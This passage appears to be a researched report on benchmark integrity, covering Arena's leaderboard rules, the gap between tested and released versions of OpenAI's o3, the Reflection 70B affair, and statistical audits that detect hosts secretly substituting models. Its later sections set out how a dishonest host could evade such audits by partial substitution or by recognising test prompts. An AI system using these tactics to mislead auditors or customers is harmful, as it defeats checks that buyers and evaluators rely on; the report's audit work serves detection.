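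The Decoder's article contains no response from Meta. Al-Dahle's 2025 denial does not contradict LeCun, because Meta could have used different versions for different tests without training any of them on the test questions. LeCun's account is credible, especially since Meta had already admitted using a special version on Arena, but it is too vague to justify discounting any particular score in the launch table.

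### The rules now

The mid-2025 version of LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed vendors to test several variants before release. It also promised to list retired models publicly and, from July 2025, to release all votes behind the leaderboard. If a vendor had tested more than ten variants in parallel, a later version marked the released model's rating as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

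Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, directly address the Maverick case. The leaderboard lists only models that are generally available to the public or about to be released. For an unreleased model, the vendor must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again.

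The rules on selection are looser. Vendors may still test several anonymous variants, see the results privately and withdraw any variants they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each vendor to, for example, three variants at a time, but Arena has adopted neither proposal. If Arena tested a model anonymously, it now marks the model's rating as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, however many variants the vendor tested. This policy covers more models than the 2025 rule but no longer specifies a number of votes.

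Two smaller changes also affect how much a reader can trust a rating. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* let the vendor of a public model choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that can alter a model's tone without changing its weights. The current text omits that permission but doesn't forbid the practice. Arena also promised in its 2025 policy to release all the votes behind the leaderboard, but now promises only a fraction of its data, so outsiders may have less to check the ratings with.

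The policy does not explain how Arena would discover that a released model differs from the tested one. For an open model such as Maverick, Arena can download the weights and run a new round of battles, as it did in April 2025. For a closed model, it must rely mainly on the vendor's written assurance and on differences in the answers. Users noticed the difference in Maverick partly because one version used far more emojis, and they could easily miss a subtler change.

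## OpenAI's o3, 2024 to 2025: a tested version that was not the released one

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on December 20, 2024, with a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which earlier models had scored under 2%. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model called o3, and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, measured its score at about 10%. The ARC Prize Foundation had tested o3 on its own puzzles in December, and it measured much lower scores when it tested the released version. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December.

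### A test that checks only the final answer

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 because the best models had nearly solved the older mathematics tests. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students. Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, consists of research-level problems.

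The model can reason at length and run Python code. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing one earns none, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Nobody grades the proof. When Tier 4 came out, models had solved only three of its problems across all attempts, and henry reports that those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but poorly justified.

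This kind of scoring makes secrecy essential, because a leaked list of a few hundred answers would be enough for a perfect score. For data security, Epoch tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through an outside host, Fireworks, instead of DeepSeek's own API. The host's error rate was so high that Epoch could use only a random sample of 100 problems from the first three tiers. ARC Prize similarly protected its questions by declining to run its verified tests on Fable 5.

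### Who paid, and who could see the solutions

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know it. Under the terms in Epoch AI's January 2025 statement, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch may test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore had no comparable access.

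Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before the November launch but got permission only ahead of the o3 announcement, when it disclosed the funding in its paper. It did not explain then that OpenAI could see problems and solutions. That became public in January, after contributors and researchers had started asking questions. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Epoch accepted the blame for not doing so.

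The Decoder reported that Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch had disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. A verbal agreement is hard to enforce, and even if OpenAI kept to it, the company could still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, as vendors can with private variants on Arena. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. If true, that would also rule out using the problems to choose between versions, but outsiders can't verify his claim.

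A holdout set could have provided a partial check, but Epoch had not finished one when OpenAI announced the score. In January it was still preparing 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions without the solutions. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that "Epoch can't vouch for it until we independently evaluate the model". The o3 that Epoch tested in April was a different model, so that test could not show whether the December score was right.

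### What the holdout set shows about later models

Epoch has since reported results separately for the problems it holds back. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and the questions for all of them. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and had neither questions nor solutions for the other 20. Epoch tested GPT-5.4 Pro before its release:

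| GPT-5.4 Pro | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions, the model should have scored higher in the middle column. It scored ten points higher there in Tiers 1–3, but far lower in Tier 4. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. The Tier 4 difference comes fairly close, since Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, puts the chance of a difference at least this unusual at about 7%. But training on the solutions should have had the opposite effect. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. It solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of them were held out.

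These results are reassuring, though the holdout set is too small to exclude a modest advantage. The ten-point difference in Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the comparison could reliably detect an advantage from OpenAI's access only if it were worth around 15 points or more. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty, and the results concern models later than the December version of o3. The best argument against memorisation by that version is its score, because a model that had memorised most of the solutions would probably have scored far more than 25%.

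### Why 25% became 10%

OpenAI ran the December test itself, and Fortune (2025) reported a score of just over 25%. Epoch published its own result for the released model on April 18, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Chance cannot explain the 15-point difference. The standard error is about 3.2 points for OpenAI's 25% on 180 problems and about 1.8 points for Epoch's 10% on 290, so the gap is about four times the standard error of the difference.

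Epoch said that it had not been involved in OpenAI's test and could only suggest reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computation for each question. The problems also differed, since OpenAI's score came from a November 2024 version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used a February 2025 version with 290.

The change of problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In December, o3 solved about 45 of 180 problems. If the newer set kept all of the old problems and o3 failed all 110 additions, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%. Epoch had made ten problems public and removed them from the private set. Even if all ten were old problems that o3 had solved, the score would be about 12%. These assumptions are extreme, and the true effect was probably much smaller, unless Epoch had also replaced many of the original problems.

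More computation per question is a more likely explanation for the 15-point gap. OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score, which matched Epoch's result according to an April news report reprinted by BusinessGhana. So when OpenAI tested the preview model with lighter settings, it scored roughly what the released model scored four months later. Most of the gap may therefore come from the settings, though the problem sets differed and a better harness could have offset a weaker model.

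Epoch's token limit may also have affected o3's result. In November 2025 Epoch raised the limit tenfold, to a million tokens per problem, because models kept running out. If the earlier limit was already in force in April, the released o3 had about 100,000 tokens for each problem, some of which can take a specialist days to solve.

We don't know how much the harness contributed, but a more recent case shows how large the effect can be. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the model must find its way through unfamiliar interactive environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% through the benchmark's standard interface and 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* states in a footnote that its harness changes two settings to better match real-world use, and that the changes do not specifically target the test.

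The last possible explanation for the lower score is that the model itself changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released o3 for speed, cost and real-world use, and that its results could differ from those of the December version. Candid.Technology quotes Zhou as saying that the changes made the model "more useful in general". Zhou's account confirms the substitution and gives a sensible commercial reason for it, but does not show how much of the drop came from the new weights and how much from using less compute on each answer.

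### The same model in a test run by the builder

ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize keeps 100 of these puzzles in a "semi-private" set, which it does not publish but sends to companies' models during tests.

In December 2024 ARC Prize ran o3 on this set itself. Its *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports the scores and states that one configuration used 172 times as much computation as the other. When OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, it confirmed that the released model was not the version tested in December, and ARC Prize added a note to the top of its original post. Six days later ARC Prize published new scores in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

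| Version | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, December 2024 | Low compute | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | High compute | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low reasoning effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium reasoning effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | High reasoning effort | No official score |

"Low" meant different things in the December and April runs. In December, the high-compute run made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, so the low-compute run, with 1/172 of the computation, made about six. The released model, tested in April, has low and medium settings that customers can choose to control how long it reasons before answering. The December "low" run may therefore have used far more computation than the April one.

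The medium score counts seven puzzles as wrong because the model returned no answer. Solving all seven would have raised the score to 60%, still well below the preview's. At high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. It tended to return answers to the easier puzzles first, so the 82% can't be compared directly with the preview's similar results. ARC Prize rightly left this run off its leaderboard, since counting the missing answers as failures would have given about 30%, and ignoring them would have given a score for an unusually easy set of puzzles.

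Because ARC Prize used the same set and published the settings, outsiders can estimate how much the reduction in computation mattered. In December, 172 times more computation raised the score by about 12 points, or a little over five points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a fall from 75.7% to 53% would require a cut of more than ten thousandfold. According to *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024), the low-compute run cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. The released model at medium effort cost $2.52 per task on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Prices are only a rough guide to computation, and a cut could lower the score more when computation is already low, but the actual cut was probably far too small to explain the fall.

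Training is the more likely explanation. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, while the released model had not been trained on it directly. The December score therefore came from a model trained specifically on this kind of puzzle. This was not cheating, because the puzzles came from the public training set, which exists for this purpose. OpenAI also said that, unlike the preview, the released model could take images as input and was tuned for chat and other products.

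This would also explain why the results on the two benchmarks seem to point to different causes. On FrontierMath, where OpenAI says it did no special training, the preview with lighter settings did about as well as the released model. On ARC-AGI-1, which the preview had been trained for, it scored far higher than the released model even at its lower setting. The evidence is too thin to be sure, particularly for FrontierMath.

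### What an independent runner could and could not do

The same mismatch appeared in a test that the vendor ran and in one that the benchmark's builder ran. ARC Prize's December scores were accurate, but it could test only the model that OpenAI supplied, and that model never went on sale. Someone who bought o3 in April expecting it to score 76% on these puzzles would have been wrong, and more careful testing by ARC Prize could not have prevented that mistake.

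ARC Prize's independence did make the mismatch much easier to understand afterwards. It had a record of what it ran in December, repeated the test on the same set, and published both results with their settings. On FrontierMath, Epoch had to guess at OpenAI's harness and computation. ARC Prize also started calling the December model "o3-preview". OpenAI would have avoided much of the confusion by using that name from the start.

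The o3 case is milder than Meta's use of the experimental Maverick. Meta advertised its rating when a different Maverick was already available for download. OpenAI had not released any o3 in December 2024, so its score described the only o3 that existed. The problem arose when OpenAI later gave the same name to a different model, though it could reasonably have changed its plans in the meantime. OpenAI confirmed the change to ARC Prize on release day, so the substitution was disclosed to anyone who read the updated post, but not to someone who remembered only the 25% from December.

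### Other ties between vendors and builders

The terms of OpenAI's FrontierMath funding are unusual, but companies that sell models often fund the organisations that test them. ARC Prize thanked OpenAI for credits that paid for additional testing of o3, which produced the lower scores. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits. Epoch disclosed the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4, where API errors affected eight of the 48 problems and were generally counted as wrong answers, so the payment does not seem to have made Epoch more lenient.

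Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, previously ran Scale AI, a data company that helped build Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark that Meta's models may be tested on. Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released the benchmark in January 2025, while Wang was still running Scale AI. In June 2025 Meta bought a large minority stake in the company and hired him.

Meta probably did not influence the questions, since the exam came out months before the deal. Most of the questions are public, so inside access would matter mainly for the private set that the builders kept to detect overfitting. There is no public evidence that Meta has seen those questions or that the connection has raised its score. Still, when Meta reports a score on this exam, it is reasonable to ask who can see the private questions, just as people asked OpenAI about FrontierMath. Epoch now discloses such access in advance.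 When it invited mathematicians to a FrontierMath symposium, it told them that OpenAI was funding the project and had access to the problems, except for a held-out set.

### FrontierMath in late 2026

The o3 scores are now only of historical interest, partly because the benchmark contained errors. According to henry, OpenAI noticed during its own testing that there were more mistakes than expected, so OpenAI's access to the benchmark had at least one benefit. Epoch then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspicious problems, which mathematicians reviewed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the corrected benchmark, released on June 12, 2026. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. o3's scores of 25% and 10% came from versions that predate these corrections, so neither is comparable with a score on the new version.

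Epoch still runs the evaluations shown on its own results pages, and it publishes the task code. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, as Epoch discloses on the benchmark's page. In its launch table of September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4. According to a general note under the table, the GPT evaluations ran in OpenAI's research environment or through its API. It is unclear from this who ran the Tier 4 evaluation, because Epoch could also have used the API.

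The 97.6% score matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems now in Tier 4. Unless Epoch has since given OpenAI the problems it was withholding, OpenAI could not have tested the model on all 41 by itself, so Epoch probably ran this evaluation or at least took part in it. OpenAI's table lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% and henry gives 90.2%, a difference of only one problem.

Epoch now considers Tier 4 saturated. At least one model has solved each problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved the last one. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, observed that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts and that GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own.

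Epoch's next test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), uses problems with no known solutions that could leak. A model has to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, writing each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. All models work in the same published harness with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. A vendor could still train a model on a proof it had found in advance, but it would have to solve an open problem to get one.

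## Hosted models that may not be the advertised one, and statistical tests that detect it

ARC Prize could compare two versions of o3 because OpenAI confirmed that there were two. Users of Reflection 70B, which the startup HyperWrite released in September 2024, could not even establish which company's model was answering them. Many concluded that it was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Researchers have since published several statistical tests for detecting model substitution. The tests need only the text that an endpoint returns and a trusted source of text to compare it with. They detect a complete swap fairly easily, but a partial swap is much harder to detect.

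### Reflection 70B

Matt Shumer, the head of HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B on September 5, 2024, as "the world's top open-source model". Shumer described it as a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with extra training that taught it to notice and correct its own mistakes. Sahil Chaudhary, the founder of the data company Glaive AI, supplied the training data and ran the model's private API. Shumer published the weights along with a table of scores. Chaudhary repeated the tests about a month later, and VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists both sets of results:

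| Benchmark | Announced | Chaudhary's rerun | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

Outsiders got much worse results from the weights they downloaded. Two days after the launch, Artificial Analysis reported that Reflection's MMLU score matched that of the older Llama 3 70B and was well below that of Llama 3.1 70B, the model it was supposed to improve on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and gave some testers access to the private API. VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024) reports that Artificial Analysis found "impressive performance" there, though still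 below the announced level, and warned that it could not verify which model it had tested. HyperWrite then uploaded new weights. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that these also did significantly worse than the private API. Another tester ran a hosted copy of the weights on eight subjects of the harder MMLU-Pro, with results that appear in a Hugging Face discussion started by gileneo (2024). Reflection was about level with Llama 3.1 70B in seven subjects and three points ahead in mathematics.

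People began to suspect that the private API was serving Claude when it became available to everyone through OpenRouter. According to Iaso's *Reflection is cooked*, users recognised Claude almost at once and found that something was deleting the word "Claude" from the answers. Users also got the endpoint to reveal its system prompt and examined how it tokenized text.

A model calling itself Claude is weak evidence that it is Claude, because it could have learned to do this from training on Claude's answers. Answers that skip the word "Claude" are more suspicious, since they suggest a filter between the model and the user. The most convincing evidence concerns the tokenizer, the fixed procedure that cuts text into tokens. Different model families cut text differently, and the difference can show in where an answer stops when it is limited to a set number of tokens. Extra training normally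 leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so a variant of Llama should cut text the way Llama does. Chaudhary acknowledged in September that people had seen signs of a different tokenizer and a skipped "Claude", and said he was trying to find out why.

One defender of the model objected that none of this happened when he ran the downloaded weights, which is what he should have found if the endpoint was serving a different model.

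Chaudhary denied from the start that he had served another company's model. In his later account, he said that the API had run on Glaive's own machines, that he had used neither Claude nor a word filter, and that he could reproduce some of the strange behaviour with his own model. He released the weights, training data and evaluation code so that others could check, but these files can't show what the server returned in early September. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary could have spent the month training a model to imitate the behaviour. This is speculation, but the released files don't rule it out.

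He also found that a bug in how the evaluation code handled responses from an external API had inflated the MATH and GSM8K scores. He said he had reproduced all but two of the original results. Yuchen Jin, whose company Hyperbolic had hosted the model, replied that at least four had changed, and the table supports Jin. Shumer eventually conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". Summiz's *Final Reflection 70B Update*, a machine-written summary of Shumer's video about the affair, adds that Shumer had no direct access to the weights before the launch, and that he later retrained the model on Chaudhary's data and got significantly lower scores than those announced.

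So the announced scores were wrong, and the model behind the private API was better than the one people could download. Testing that endpoint did not test the released model, whoever made the model behind it. There is strong evidence, but no proof, that the endpoint returned Claude's answers at least some of the time. The claim that the team switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o after users noticed Claude is only a rumour. Even if the endpoint did serve Claude, Claude didn't necessarily produce the launch scores, because the bug explains part of the inflation in two of them.

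If the main accusation is correct, the substitution was fully hidden, whereas Meta had at least mentioned beside the rating that it used the experimental Maverick.

### Why the score reveals little

Reflection's weights and its private API differed so much that the gap was visible in ordinary benchmark scores. A host that wants to save money can make substitution less conspicuous by sending only some requests to a cheaper model.

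Suppose that a benchmark has 200 tasks and the advertised model solves about half of them. The host secretly gives 8% of the tasks to a model that is 20 points weaker. The second model answers 16 tasks, and the expected score falls by

0.08 × 20 = 1.6 points,

or about three correct answers. The standard error of the score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 3.5 points.

The drop is less than half of that. An auditor who knew the advertised model's exact accuracy could flag any score so low that an honest host would produce it only 5% of the time. This test would flag this dishonest host only about 12% of the time, and catching it four times out of five would take about 6,000 tasks. In practice nobody knows the true accuracy, and measuring it with equal care would raise the requirement to about 12,000 tasks each for the advertised model and the hosted one, which is more than most benchmarks have.

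A benchmark scores each answer as right or wrong, which discards nearly all the differences between models' writing. Newer tests for model substitution therefore analyze the text of the answers.

### Comparing two samples of text

A language model normally gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, so an auditor can't simply check whether the endpoint's answer matches a reference answer. Each model has a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt, and the auditor has to decide, from only a sample of each, whether the endpoint's answers and the reference answers come from the same distribution.

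Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set the problem up in this way. In their main experiments the auditor takes 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article for the model to continue, and collects about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint and ten from the reference. The test then compares answers to the same prompt in pairs, and counts the positions at which the two texts have the same token. This gives three averages: A for pairs of reference answers, B for pairs of endpoint answers, and C for mixed pairs with one of each. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

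D = A + B − 2C.

If both sides serve the same model, a mixed pair should be as similar as any other pair, and D should be close to zero. If two reference answers agree in 12 positions on average, two endpoint answers in 14, and a mixed pair in 9, then D = 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8.

To judge whether 8 is large, the auditor can pool all the answers, repeatedly shuffle them at random into two groups and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as high as the real one, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same. This sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference.

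With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power was 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had altered by compressing the weights or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). The test could rarely distinguish full-precision weights from 16-bit ones. When one model completely replaced another, it detected every swap in every trial among 13 models, including five closed ones from OpenAI, except for pairs within the Llama family. For those pairs the power was about 75%, even between versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

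Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if it differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision, so that a host would not fail merely for using the usual 16-bit format. Eleven endpoints failed. The false-alarm rate for each endpoint was at most about 1%, so chance should have produced fewer than one failure. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

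Perplexity's endpoints failed for all four models. The output of its Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, did. This doesn't prove that Perplexity swapped the model, because its answers were unusually similar to one another, which could also come from different sampling settings. A failed audit shows only that the endpoint's text differs from the reference text, and compressed weights, a system prompt, a software fault or another model can each cause that. Together.ai passed every test and disclosed that it compressed its models. The paper discloses that Liang is one of Together.ai's founders.

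A failure also can't be converted into a number of benchmark points. On a coding test, D accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gaps between endpoints. Some endpoints were equally bad at the tasks but wrote very different wrong answers.

### One request per prompt

A host could notice an auditor asking the same question ten times, because this is an unusual way to use an API. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid the repetition by taking prompts from real conversations and sending each one to the endpoint only once. The auditor generates the repeated responses locally, with a trusted copy of the model.

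For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers with the local model, then scores these and the endpoint's answer by how unlikely their tokens are under the local model. At each point in an answer, the local model orders all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' positions in that order. The auditor then ranks the endpoint's answer against the local ones. If 30 of the 100 local answers have lower scores and none are tied with it, its rank r is 0.30.

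An endpoint that serves the same model is equally likely to land anywhere, so over many prompts the ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many ranks near 1, for example, would mean that the endpoint keeps choosing words the advertised model finds unlikely. To measure the unevenness, the auditor sorts the n ranks from lowest to highest and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]².

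The fraction (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th rank would fall if the ranks were evenly spaced, so ω² grows as the ranks move away from those positions. The auditor rejects the endpoint if an endpoint serving the advertised model would produce a value at least this high less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues used 100 requests per audit and varied the share of answers that came from a substitute from 0% to 100%. Against copies compressed to 4 bits per weight, their test's power, averaged over these shares, was 39% for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 64% for Llama 3.2 3B. With the same number of requests, the Gao test's average power was 21%, 50% and 63%. Neither test averaged more than 16% against 8-bit copies. This is a weakness, but perhaps not a serious one for benchmarks, since a copy that is so hard to tell from the original may also score about the same.

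The team also tried the tests on real hosts. Each test flagged Llama 3.2 3B on Nebius and Novita as different from the local copy in more than 94% of trials. The Gao test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service in every trial, but the rank test did so in only 19%. The service left out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position, so the characters no longer matched. With the space restored, the Gao test flagged the model in 21% of trials.

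A different kind of GPU can raise the false positive rate even when the model is the advertised one. With the same weights on different GPUs, the rank test rejected the model in 6% to 9% of trials and the Gao test in 8% to 14%, although both were set to a 5% false positive rate. Small numerical differences between the GPUs may be the reason.

### How a host can avoid detection

A host that expects an audit can make it much less likely to succeed. Will Cai, Tianneng Shi, Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song tested detection methods against such evasion in 2025. Zhu and colleagues summarise three of the tactics that Cai's team studied: serving a compressed copy of the advertised model, substituting at random for only some requests, and recognising benchmark questions.

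The simplest methods fail to detect when a host has substituted a compressed copy of the advertised model. Asking the model for its name doesn't help if the copy gives the same name, and Cai and colleagues found that programs trained to recognise a model's style also failed to detect compression.

Random substitution weakens the statistical tests, and for the Gao test the loss is easy to calculate. If the host uses a substitute for a share ρ of requests, the difference between the two average outputs shrinks in proportion to ρ. D is the square of that difference, so

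D(ρ) = ρ² × D(1),

where D(1) is the value for a complete replacement. At a 10% substitution rate, D is only a hundredth of its full value, and in the earlier example it would fall from 8 to 0.08. The auditor would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to see the difference as clearly.

A host that recognises test prompts can send them all to the genuine model and pass any audit. Tests that repeat prompts are the most exposed, but public benchmarks are vulnerable too because anyone can look up the questions. The host could answer the benchmark with the advertised model and give paying customers a cheaper one, so the score would be accurate for the advertised model but misleading about the service customers get. Natural prompts are harder to recognise, but Zhu and colleagues had not tried their test against a host that knew exactly how it worked.

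Cai and colleagues found that when an API returns log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token, they provide stronger evidence than text because an auditor can compare them with the reference model's. Cai and colleagues also discussed trusted execution environments, secure hardware that can produce proof (attestation) of which model it is running. They thought this could let a host prove that it serves the advertised model, but an auditor can't use it unless the host installs the hardware and agrees to be checked.

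### Counting the answers that do not fit

In a partial substitution, only a few answers come from another model, so it may be easier to look for those answers individually than for a shift in the average. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues at TokenRhythm Technologies, October 2026) does this with one request per prompt. The test requires the advertised model's weights but no locally generated answers to the audit prompts.

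The local model reads each of the endpoint's answers and calculates the surprisal of every token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has 6.9. The local model's own probabilities also determine how much surprisal to expect at each position and how much it should vary. The score for a whole answer is

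z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is its expected value and σₜ² is its variance. If an answer has a total surprisal of 52 where the model expects 30, with a standard deviation of 6, then z is about 3.7.

Honest hosts use different temperatures and other settings, often without documenting them, which can make every answer look more or less surprising than expected. The auditor recalculates all the scores at temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the temperature at which they sum to almost zero. This removes a shift across the whole batch. Answers from another model still stand out, and the auditor counts those with z above 3.

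To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the advertised model locally in 16 to 19 plausible configurations that vary in temperature, system prompt, compression and penalty for repeated words. For each configuration, the auditor simulates audits and finds the count that only 5% of them exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one answer in 200 would score above 3. The actual thresholds were between five and eight because some honest configurations produce odd answers. A 10% substitution puts about 20 answers from another model in a batch of 200, so the alarm goes off if somewhat under half of them stand out.

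Including such penalties in the calibration mattered because Alibaba applies one on its own service for Qwen3.8-27B, one of the two audited models. Without them, the test would have flagged Alibaba's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits.

Mei and colleagues measured false alarms on 26 ordinary endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the rate never exceeded 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges. To measure power, they mixed answers from known substitutes into batches from the genuine model. The table gives the chance of detecting a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests:

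| Substitute | Maximum answer length | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside host | 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous release, from an outside host | 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, from the developer | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 30 tokens | 29% | 83% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 tokens | 76% | 100% | 100% |

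In the earlier example, a second model answered 8% of 200 tasks, and an auditor who looked only at the score had a 12% chance of noticing. Based on interpolation from the table, a text audit of the same size would almost certainly detect the second model if it were DeepSeek's. If it were the previous Qwen release and the answers were short, the chance of detection would be between 9% and 33%, not much better than with the score alone.

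The third row is odd because the previous release is the same model as in the second row, yet the test usually detected it at a 10% rate when it came from an outside host and never when it came from the developer. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Hosting settings evidently affect the result as much as the choice of model does, and a careful cheat could exploit that.

In this comparison, both older tests, the Gao test and the rank test, had zero power at 10% substitution, with the same 200 requests and a threshold that covered all the honest configurations. These results call for some caution, because Mei and colleagues adapted both tests themselves and chose the conditions. But they also ran the Gao test with its usual ten answers per prompt, and it still missed substitution rates of up to 25%. That is plausible given the formula for D, since at 25% substitution the statistic has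 only a sixteenth of its full value.

The false-alarm rates are also somewhat uncertain, because the team classed endpoints as honest from their advertised precision, their documentation and a short check of the temperature setting. If one of the 26 occasionally made undisclosed substitutions, the team would have counted a missed detection as a correct pass. The test flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of longer ones. That alarm is useful to a buyer who wants the unmodified model but would mislead someone investigating fraud.

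The experiments also used answers of at most 400 tokens, and the short-answer experiments ran with reasoning switched off. Benchmark runs on current models often involve long reasoning that the API doesn't return, and it is unclear how well the test would work on the short final answers alone.

### When only the vendor has the model

The rank test and API-TAIL both require running a trusted copy of the advertised model locally. They can expose a reseller that advertises Llama, Qwen or another open model but serves something else. Mei and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that document deceptive model claims and opaque routing among such resellers. Neither test works on closed models such as Claude Fable 5 or o3, because only the vendor has the weights.

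The Gao test is more flexible because it needs only two samples of text, and either can come from an API. An auditor in September 2024 could have compared Reflection's private endpoint with the released weights and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Anthropic's API. The endpoint would probably have differed from plain Claude too, because a system prompt changes the answers. But D also measures distance, so the auditor could have checked whether the endpoint was closer to Claude or to Llama, which would have been better evidence than screenshots.

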